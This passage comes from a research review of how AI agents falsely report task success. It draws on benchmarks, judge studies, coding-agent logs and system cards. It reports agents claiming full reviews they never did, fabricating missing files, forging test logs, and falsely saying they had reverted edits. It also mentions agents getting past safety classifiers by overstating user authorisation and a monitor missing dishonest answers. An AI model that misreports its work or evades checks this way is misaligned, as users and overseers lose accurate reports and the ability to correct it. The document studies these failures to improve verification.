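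Confident wording seems to be part of the problem. Whatever the outcome, three of the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite admissions of failure as confident claims, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. This changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, in 11 of 45 cases each. But removing the closing message raised Claude's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges also had trouble interpreting the actions.

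Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, where no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.54, but that result is much less informative. All 200 AppWorld runs in the test had failed. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and because the right answer was always no, a perfect judge would have scored 0.5.

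Im's results support the finding for customer service and extend it to a newer model. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the 120 runs with human labels, but its verdicts depended heavily on whether it had the company's policy. Without the policy, it accepted 44 of 55 fully correct runs and 19 of 53 in which the agent had made a wrong decision about changing the records. With the policy, it accepted only 15 of the correct runs and 2 of the wrong ones.

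Im calls the judge that was given the policy over-strict, and it agreed with the human labels less often than the judge without the policy. But it may be the better check for an agent that can start again without harm, because its ratio of true to false acceptances is about 7, compared with about 2 without the policy. It rejected nearly three quarters of correct runs, which would be a serious problem in live customer service, where an agent cannot easily undo a refund. The sample was also small, and Im chose it partly to include runs on which the automatic checks disagreed.

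A simple rule did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model was given the whole conversation but not the policy. The rule checked whether the task called for any change to the records and whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed 6 of them. However, the rule cannot tell whether a change was the right one, and someone must specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

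Judges can do considerably better when the result is visible. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested them on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Each time the researchers chose the judge that did best on five sets of tasks and tested it on a sixth, it was 86% to 95% accurate. Some errors came from changes that don't show on the screen, such as an item deleted from a database. Customer-service judges face this problem in most runs.

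In Bai and colleagues' robot tasks, a fresh judge was given only the final images the agent had already received. It identified 70% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 81% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same model as the agent, so the model could often detect the failure when asked about it separately. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. How much such a judge would help agents retry also depends on how many real successes it would reject.

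Checking each action separately helped less. Bai and colleagues added a program that tested whether each grasp or placement had worked and retried those that had failed. The share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 75%, but the success rate did not improve, and only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. A robot can also complete every grasp and placement correctly and still put the wrong object in the wrong place.

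### Detecting false success from word patterns

Advani trained simple text classifiers as an alternative to the judges. They count words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to distinctive ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones indicate false success. On tasks that did not appear in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a small neural language model did no better. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

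The classifiers had one advantage in this comparison, because they had trained on thousands of labelled runs and the judges had seen none. The classifier's score may also be partly circular, because Advani's phrase search picked out false successes by expressions such as "has been" and "successfully", which were also among the classifier's most useful features. Removing the 30 most useful features barely changed its score, and it still worked without the closing message. But the first test used a random split, in which runs of the same task appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks usually fail. Neither test shows how much of the 0.83 on new tasks depends on the labelling phrases.

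The classifier's practical advantage over judges is also smaller than it looks. When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes in that set. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which is a fairer comparison.

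Half of the classifier's flags at that level were false alarms, but real successes were so common that it flagged only about 5% of them. An agent that retried every flagged run would redo most of its false successes and repeat little finished work. This depends on having labelled runs from the same kind of work. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.69. With 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the simplest version scored 0.83, so a company would have to check a few hundred or more of its own runs against the database before it could rely on the wording.

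## Tests built to see how agents report unfinished or blocked work

Customer-service benchmarks score whether a task got done, so Advani had to infer false reports from the wording of closing messages. Other researchers have built tasks specifically to study reporting. These tasks are either long but feasible, to test whether agents admit to stopping early, or impossible, to test whether agents say so.

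### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench around five file reviews. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of a company's cloud settings (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve text: vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and turning 519 documents about outstanding work into a plan for a software team. The agent writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped its review. Nothing blocks the work, and even the largest set of files fills only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once).

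Those eight models ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, also ran in Claude Code. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

A program searched each transcript for lines of text that occur in only one file. It counted a file as opened if a tool had returned at least one such line, so a keyword search could be enough to count. When an agent had left files unopened, a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 compared its report with the list of those files and decided whether the report claimed a full review, didn't mention the gap, or disclosed it. In eight repeats, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91% of these runs.

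Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Of their reports on those runs, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% claiming a full review and 27.5% not mentioning the unopened files.

| Models | Runs with unopened files | Of these: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5) | 63% | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 (luna, terra, sol) | 73% | 48% | 45% | 6% |
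| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (text reviews only) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Four open-weight models | 61% | 61% | 14% | 25% |

The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. In another, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had skipped 46, including one with a flaw that its review missed. Other reports were accurate but misled by omission. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. The same models sometimes reported their gaps well. One Claude Opus 5 run read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed which groups they came from, and called the unread proofs "the main gap in what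 I'm telling you".

A good reviewer may search for the riskiest passages and read only those, so the test penalises agents for misreporting what they read, not for skipping files. Its lenient rule also counts shallow reviews as complete. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

To measure the effect on users, Smyth and colleagues planted 15 flaws across the five sets of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the flaws they should have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the flaws whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the rest, so the misses came from not reading the relevant lines rather than from the false claim itself. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 76.8%, partly because many were working on the proofs, where the flaws were hardest to spot, but a user who learns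 of the gap knows to look again.

The reviewing agent already had the information it needed to retry. It could list the files in the folder, and its transcript recorded which ones it had opened. A short script could compare the two and send the agent back to the unopened files, so an oracle for this part of the job was available with little effort. An airline agent that misreads a refund policy, by contrast, has to find new evidence to discover its mistake.

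The agents' reports were a poor substitute. If a program repeats each review until the report mentions no gap, the false acceptance rate, *f*, is 80.4%. Even if every complete review passes (*t* = 1), the chance of ending with a complete review rises only from 32% to 37%.

These rates come from long, tedious file reviews and may not apply to shorter reviews or other kinds of work. The researchers refined the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and used large sets of files because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour.

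Tests in other fields also find agents finishing too early, although they check the agent's claim against the outcome instead of the transcript. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents pursue cases on behalf of patients. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. Of the incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent chose to finish and 21% because it reached the limit on actions. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of professional engineering work, 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended with the model declaring the work complete. Weaker models more often ran out of turns.

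### Sharing the work among subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether splitting up a tedious review would help, in another 1,200 runs with the three Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models. In half of the runs, the agent had to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, which are separate agents that it starts and instructs. In the other half, it had to do the whole review itself.

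| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that opened every file | 43% | 67.5% |
| Planted flaws reported | 50% | 70% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46% | 30.5% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |

Delegating to subagents made misleading reports rarer overall because more reviews were complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose it. One possible reason is that the remaining gaps were smaller, since runs with subagents opened 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% without them. Another is that the main agent may see only a subagent's summary, not the transcript that shows a file was skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

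Subagents do not explain the main result, because Claude Opus 5 and the GPT and Gemini agents never used them in the original 1,140 runs. Delegation is useful to an operator because it raises *p*, but it makes the self-check worse. It raises *f* from 81% to 94% if a report that mentions no gap counts as acceptance.

### Tasks that cannot be done

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents report when they cannot finish their work, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have finished theirs. They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, then broke or removed the agent's tools, or asked for files that did not exist or did not contain the answer. The 11 models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now several generations old.

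The researchers used a judge built on GPT-5 to check whether each final answer reported the problem. They counted a guess or an invented document as honest if the agent labelled it as such.

| What blocked the task | What counted as a false report | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
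| The file opened but lacked the information | Answering without reporting the lack | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting that it was missing | 61% | 0–83% |

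Agents also wrote the missing file themselves, without disclosing that they had made it up, in 22% of cases in one download task and 45% in the other. Some then opened the fabricated file and analysed it as though they had downloaded it. The fabricated files included medical records and policy reports. An agent that took over later would find a file with the expected name and location.

GPT-5 reported every missing file, and when it wrote a substitute file, it labelled the contents as synthetic. But in 62.5% of cases where the reading tool was broken, it answered without reporting the failure.

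All of these tasks have a *p* of zero, so the best possible result is an honest failure. The rates in the table are values of *f*. If a program reran an agent with an *f* of 63% until the agent reported no problem, about 95% of tasks would end in a false success within three independent attempts.

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models with high rates of false reports. Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report an error. Removing this requirement lowered the rate of false reports from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal lowered it from 64–83% to 25–50%. In the download tasks, removing the follow-up question about the file made agents somewhat more likely to report the failed download, but no less likely to fabricate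 the file.

The researchers suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch because it is just one more line of text. The format experiments are consistent with the first explanation, but none tests the second. Despite the paper's title, its definition covers any report that makes the work look more successful than the transcript shows, whatever the agent intended.

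The tests are artificial in some ways, although broken tools and missing files do occur in real work. An agent doing real work can often find another route or ask the user, but Guo and colleagues blocked some alternatives, for instance by stopping agents from reading files with their own code. The results also don't show how often users receive false reports, because that depends partly on how often real tasks get blocked.

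### Checks that inherit the agent's misreading

An agent can also read everything, describe its actions accurately and still be wrong about the result. Smyth and colleagues saw this when they gave a model a single flawed proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form and so found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

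A similar problem arises when an agent tests its work against its own misreading of the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent cannot catch the error if it picks up the same misreading, for example from the first agent's code, tests or explanation. Two copies of one model may also misread a task the same way without any contact.

Turing, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, has published the largest set of figures on how agents report unfinished work. It contributed tasks to Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks for agents. The best agents pass about 34% of them, according to Terminal-Bench. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) describes 3,600 attempts at 45 of Turing's own tasks by ten combinations of model and software. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones. They claimed success in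 80.6% of successful attempts and 84.3% of failed ones. The ratio of these last two rates, *t*/*f*, is about 0.96, so an agent that retried until it claimed success would do slightly worse than one that tried once.

In 65.4% of the failures, the agent ran its own check, took the result as a pass and declared success. One agent had to write a program that always gives the same output. It ran the program 100 times and got identical results, but each run divided the work in the same way, and the output changed when the grader divided it differently. Another agent had to keep a forecast's error below a stated limit. It confirmed that the table had 2,400 rows and no missing values, but never calculated the error.

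Park attributes 38.4% of the failures to misreading the problem. This figure is weak evidence about agents in general, because Turing classified failures partly by the trap in each task, and 18 of the 45 tasks had a trap that could lead agents to misread the problem. The comparison between successes and failures also mixes tasks of different difficulty, and Turing has a commercial interest in the topic. Terminal-Bench's own release includes pass rates but no figures on what agents claimed. Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026), who work for Scale AI, another data supplier, report in a post also titled *Terminal-Bench 3.0* that agents execute well but often misjudge the problem. The post includes no numbers.

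Some apparent misreadings may be caused by faults in the task. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) audited the records from the making of Terminal-Bench 3.0, which cover many more tasks than the 74 released. They found 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly, but judged only 78 of them validly unsolved. Of the other 47, the task author's own solution failed in 14, technical breakdowns dominated in 8, agents could pass 4 only by getting around the grader, and 21 lacked enough evidence that a solution existed. Park says that Turing removed failures caused by its graders and software, but does not describe how.

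*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* examined ten models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers recreated the first complete solution from each run in a fresh environment, graded it, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's first check. On average, the check passed 90% of correct solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, a *t*/*f* ratio of 2.3. The agents then repaired about half of the errors they detected, and their success rate rose from 32% at the first complete solution to 57% at the end of the run.

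These self-checks were clearly useful, whereas Turing's agents seemed to learn almost nothing from theirs. Timing probably explains part of the difference. A first draft often has faults that show up as soon as the program runs, and agents fix many of them. The errors left at the end are mostly ones the agent's checks cannot detect, so its final claim of success is much less informative than its first check. The tasks in the two studies also differ in difficulty.

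Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined leftover errors on Terminal-Bench 4. They read all 45 failed runs of one model, Kimi K3, in one harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its run). In 35 of them the agent wrote a final report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. In three, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its own work, such as a defect in its test. The grader later failed the work on exactly those points.

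In one task, an agent had to design a chip for a simple game console. The chip's picture had to match a reference image pixel by pixel, but the agent never saw the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console to compare against. Real repairs cut the number of mismatched pixels by a factor of more than 100. The agent then got the count to zero by comparing frame 40 from the chip with frame 60 from its model. When the harness prompted it to check every requirement again, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match, but 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. With a different harness, the same AI model repaired the remaining defect and passed.

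Asking the agent to check again could not expose the error, because the agent was still checking against the same thing. Writing the tests separately from the program may not be a better safeguard, because models may not write good enough tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, four models wrote tests from the written request alone. Claude Fable 5's tests passed a correct program written by a human 56% of the time and passed wrong programs 87% of the time. An agent that relied on them would do worse by retrying than by keeping its first attempt. GLM-5.2's tests passed the correct program 42% of the time and wrong ones only 17% of the time, which would make retrying worthwhile. The samples of wrong programs were small, and the models were not all tested on the same ones.

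*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests and code together. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong. It may change correct code to pass a faulty test, or drop a valid test to keep faulty code. Over several rounds, the tests and code can come to agree without meeting the user's requirements, and most of the system's failures were of this kind.

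### Obvious failures and subtle ones

Agents may report failures more honestly when the failures are obvious. A researcher working alone gave two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, four short tasks on web pages, such as logging in or deleting all but one item. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agents failed but reported success. They never reported a failure. Another five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion.

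A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, failed the login task in 34 of 89 runs by logging in and then logging itself out. It correctly took the new "Logout" link as evidence of success, but then clicked it. When the "Login" link reappeared, the agent cited that as evidence of success instead.

The researcher also caused a more obvious failure by deleting the browser's cookies partway through, which brought back the login page. In 18 of 20 such runs, Mistral Small reported that the login had failed. This is suggestive but not a clean comparison, because Mistral Small never failed the login task without interference. Its subtle failures came from other tasks, and the accidental logouts came from another model. Nobody has repeated the experiment, and the company that hosted the Llama model has since withdrawn that model.

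Guo and colleagues similarly found that 10 of their 11 models were less likely to report that a file lacked the answer than to report that the tool for reading it was broken. The agent receives an error message when the tool is broken, but it has to notice for itself that the answer is missing.

Agents also respond well to errors they can see. Li and colleagues examined 192 points in Terminal-Bench 4 runs where an agent received a sign of failure. The most common response was to diagnose the problem or make a specific repair, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases. Whether the agent received such a sign often depended on the harness. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 wrote a script that left the editing program waiting forever. One harness had no time limit on commands, so the agent received nothing more until the whole run expired. Another stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned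 an error. The agent then worked out what it had forgotten, checked the image and completed the task.

A harness can also override an honest report. While working on a website, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two runs ended there and scored zero. The third harness automatically prompted the agent twice to continue. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, used it to solve the audio version of the test, and received full marks for the task.

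## False reports in everyday use

Benchmarks let researchers check every claim an agent makes, but only on tasks they choose. The largest study of real use, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with agents such as Claude Code and Cursor on 1,639 software projects. It identified breakdowns from developers' objections, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the state of its own work.

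Most of the sessions (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's conversations with an agent as text files. Some developers publish those files with their code on GitHub, and the team collected all it could find there. These sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions came from developers who had agreed to public logging through a second tool, Entire.io, in early 2026.

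GPT-5.4, a language model, labelled the sessions in three passes. It first read each session and recorded every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, with quotations as evidence. An episode counted only if the developer then objected or corrected the agent. In the second pass, the model discarded records that their quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. In the third, it labelled the form each problem took, its cause, the damage and how it ended. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine. On another 100, the model's labels for the form of the problem matched the agreed human labels 84% of the time.

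The 22.58% is therefore a share of 16,118 episodes (about 3,640), not of sessions. Even if each of those 3,640 episodes came from a different session, they would cover at most 18% of sessions. The figure also differs from *f*, the share of failures that agents accept as successes, because it leaves out failures that no developer objected to.

In one case, a developer asked an agent to re-verify "task 211" item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code, run checks, and found all ten parts in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database had no column for it.

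The label probably misses many false successes even among these episodes. An agent that delivers faulty code usually presents it as finished, so many of the 17.82% of episodes labelled as faulty implementation could also count as false reports. But the model was instructed to label only what was central to each episode, and it gave about 70% of episodes a single label.

Among problems whose outcome is clear from the conversation, agents fixed 91% after the developer objected and 3% without an objection. The 3% understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because mistakes they repaired before the developer commented were not counted as episodes. Differences between kinds of error are more informative. Agents fixed about a fifth of the resolved problems with malformed commands on their own, probably because the command line often returns an error message at once.

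Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per developer message, while misreporting grew as a share of them. Part of that growth may have come from command-line sessions becoming more common, since misreporting made up 27% of episodes in command-line tools and 20% in code editors. Within each type of tool, the rise was not statistically significant. The share could also have risen because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster than misreporting did.

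### A change that the agent said it had undone

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied cases that users considered serious enough to report. They searched 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) in the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. In 86 of them, the agent said it had taken an action, but there was no evidence that it had. In 53, it forged evidence such as a test log, and in 50 it confidently presented flawed or unverified work as sound. An incident can belong to more than one of these groups. Al Hasan and Biswas call the first group "deception", but they use the word to describe what the agent wrote and make no claim about its intent.

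One developer complained that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, falsely reported undoing a change. The developer was patching a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs programs on Cloudflare's servers, and had told the agent: "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited an existing configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer pointed out the forbidden change, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that git diff, a command that lists changes to code, showed "no changes". The developer found that the changes were still there.

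The same agent had also added a software library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare's platform. It reported "completed" and pushed the code before the developer had verified it. The live service crashed, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version. By the developer's account, the agent's mistakes took several hours to fix.

The agent could have checked the revert with one command, whereas it would have lacked evidence if a hotel's website had timed out. Public complaints rarely include a record of what the agent executed, so it is unclear whether the agent ran that command. It may have invented the result. It may also have run git diff after committing its edits, when the command prints nothing, and misread the empty output as a sign that the edits were gone. The developer would see the same thing in both cases.

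Either way, the false report removed the reason to try again. If the agent had said the revert was incomplete, the obvious next step would have been another attempt. A developer who believed the file was clean would look for the fault elsewhere.

In another complaint, an agent rewrote part of a data-collection program that the user had told it to keep. When the program crashed, the agent explained the crash by describing code changes that had never happened. It later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The same model wrote this confession, so it is weak evidence of why the agent invented the changes.

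### Skipped work and impossible work

Some false claims can be refuted without a transcript. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), of the research lab Transluce, report that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 described running code, although it had no way to run any.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed very hard or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that did not exist. Guo and colleagues produced the same behaviour on purpose by removing files and breaking tools.

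Nolan also reports a case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described. A user asked Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag any issues and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand and Nolan does not name the user, but it closely resembles the false claims of full reviews in OverclaimBench.

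There is less evidence from tasks outside software. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that worked on open-ended goals, such as reducing global poverty. The agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and emailed charities to promote it. Most of their emails contained errors or made-up details. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An agent that measured its progress by emails sent would have greatly overestimated how many organisations it had reached.

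### What companies publish about their own traffic

AI companies see far more real use of their agents than outside researchers do, but they have published little about how often those agents make false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's safety testing, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of its coding agents. It describes this as usually minor compared with deleting important data or getting around security restrictions.

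To predict how a new model will behave, OpenAI gives it the opening part of real coding tasks from its own staff and has it continue them. Another model imitates the tools' responses, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the simulation. A monitor then grades any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The imitation is fairly good, as GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated run 42% of the time when asked to pick the real one from a pair.

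OpenAI's chart of the results focuses on level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The longest bar represents about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Ordinary overclaiming is usually rated below level 3, so this small figure is almost no guide to how common it is.

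In one research case that OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol changed an internal draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, the model found that the script had set the result to the known answer, and that the calculation meant to produce that answer had never done so. Such a script gives the expected result whether or not the equation is right, so as a check it has an *f* of 1. OpenAI's summary adds that the model knew it had not verified the equation, but this is the judgment of another model, the monitor, which wrote the summary.

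OpenAI ran a similar simulation on ChatGPT conversations. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI checked the method against labelled real traffic from GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

The monitoring may also miss false reports, because OpenAI judges misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. In separate tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, a monitor that read only the chain of thought missed some dishonest answers. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had often reasoned that the fault was temporary, or even planned to disclose it, but its final message could still present unverified work as complete.

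### When one agent's report is another agent's input

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A main agent that sees only a subagent's summary may repeat a false claim that is consistent with everything it has seen.

When a job is split among several agents, the overall report of success can also be false often, even if each agent's report is usually true. Suppose a main agent divides a job among ten subagents. Each completes its part 90% of the time, and half of those that fail report success anyway, so a single report of success is true about 95% of the time. If the main agent reruns every part that is reported as failed, all ten subagents will eventually report success. But if the subagents fail independently, the chance that all ten parts are done is only 0.947^10,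 or 58%, compared with 35% without reruns. Further reruns cannot raise it above 58%, because the remaining failures were reported as successes and the main agent does not rerun those parts.

The main agent could check the combined result itself, for instance by running the whole program. It could also read every transcript, but that would use up much of the time and context that delegation was meant to save. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that the software should tie each claim to evidence the next agent can check, such as the commands the agent ran and the changes it made, and stop the agent safely if verification fails.

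Notes can carry claims from one session to another. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent relied on an eight-day-old file of project notes instead of checking the live code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. A note that wrongly says a task is finished could keep the next agent from attempting it.

Tang and colleagues found that problems tend to recur within a project. A session had at least one problem 52% of the time when the previous session had one, compared with 34% when it had none. Bad notes may contribute, but some projects are also harder than others, and some developers object more often.

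Agents can also make false claims to safety mechanisms. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A permission check that relies on the agent's account of the user's wishes has the same weakness as a main agent that relies on a summary.

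### Failures that nobody noticed

A false success enters these records only after somebody discovers it, which can take a long time. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, an agent set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A similar mistake that produces no bill or error message might never be discovered. The logs also miss faults that developers notice and quietly fix themselves.

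These gaps affect estimates of *f* because the logs omit false reports that nobody caught. They also omit most honest failures, since developers have less reason to object when an agent admits it is stuck. The logs therefore don't provide the total number of failures or a representative sample of them.

The choice of source also affects how serious the failures look. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of their incidents as high or critical severity. Tang and colleagues found damage to a system in only 8.5% of episodes, and damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of 16,118. The two teams used different scales, but the gap is probably due more to people filing public complaints about disasters and mentioning smaller problems only to the agent. Most of the false reports Tang and colleagues found probably wasted some of a developer's time and reduced their trust.

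Using a model to label the records adds another uncertainty. In more than a third of the records that GPT-5.4 discarded in its second pass, an agent was faulted for not doing something that it might have done outside the log. The result also depended on the instructions. When Tang and colleagues shortened them, GPT-5.4 kept many more records, and 27 of the 30 extra ones they checked were wrong. With the full instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes in a sample of 500 sessions where GPT-5.4 had found 340, with a similar mix of problems. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, though both models could make the same mistakes.

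Percentages from real use and from benchmarks cannot be ranked against each other, because each is a share of something different.

| Study | Share with a false or misleading report | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 23% | Breakdowns that a developer objected to |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16–35%, depending on overlap between labels | Public complaints confirmed as safety failures |
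| Advani, airline tasks | 45% | Failed runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80% | Reviews that left files unopened |

Only the last two rows are based on all failures of a given kind, whether or not anyone complained, so only they can serve as a proxy for *f*. Getting a comparable figure for real use would require taking a random sample of finished tasks, checking the end state of each, and comparing it with what the agent reported. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, so it is well placed to draw such a sample.

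Evidence from real use is more helpful for showing what kinds of false report occur. Agents claimed to have read files they had not opened, reported success on impossible tasks and declared work verified after checks that missed the fault. They had done the same in purpose-built tests, so these behaviours are not just products of artificial tasks. In real use, a person may also object, and a developer's next message often pointed out the fault that the agent's own check had missed.

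## Whether false reports are mistakes or misrepresentation

A false report of success can be a mistake, where the agent wrongly judges that it succeeded, or a misrepresentation, where it detects the failure but doesn't report it. A mistaken agent has no reason to try again, so its weak self-check limits what it can achieve. An agent that detects its failure has the signal it needs to retry, but its report hides the failure from the user.

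Estimates of *f* from agents' reports therefore measure the self-check only if agents report what they believe. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and always says it is done. A user who relies on its reports stops after one attempt, with a 30% chance of success. But if the agent privately accepts 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures, then when pursuing a goal of its own it could reach 79% by retrying until it privately judges that it has succeeded. Anyone who assessed the agent from its reports would greatly underestimate its capability.

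Some cases fall between mistake and misrepresentation. A model may have evidence of its failure in its context and describe the failure correctly when asked, but otherwise never mention it or act on it.

### When the agent could be wrong

An agent whose request to cancel a hotel room timed out cannot tell whether the cancellation went through, so a false report of success may be a wrong guess stated too firmly. The reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study also seem mistaken rather than dishonest, since the patches they overrated were written by other agents and they had no work of their own to defend.

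The false reports from file reviews in OverclaimBench are harder to explain as mistakes. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination because the record that contradicts an overclaim is already in the agent's context. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. If agents were just losing track of a few files among hundreds, false claims should have been most common in nearly complete reviews.

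This makes an honest miscount unlikely to be the main cause, but does not show that the models recognised their reports as misleading. The researchers did not question the agents afterwards because they wanted to keep the test natural.

### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) describes what happened when a user did ask. Greenblatt, who also wrote Redwood Research's post on easy-to-verify software tasks, had been running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 unsupervised for long periods, often on hard tasks that a program could not easily grade. The post reports impressions from this work, with few counts, and Greenblatt warns that such use probably makes the problems more common than in ordinary coding.

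Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and said it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where a gap was hard to spot. Its final message often listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, but omitted or downplayed the gaps.

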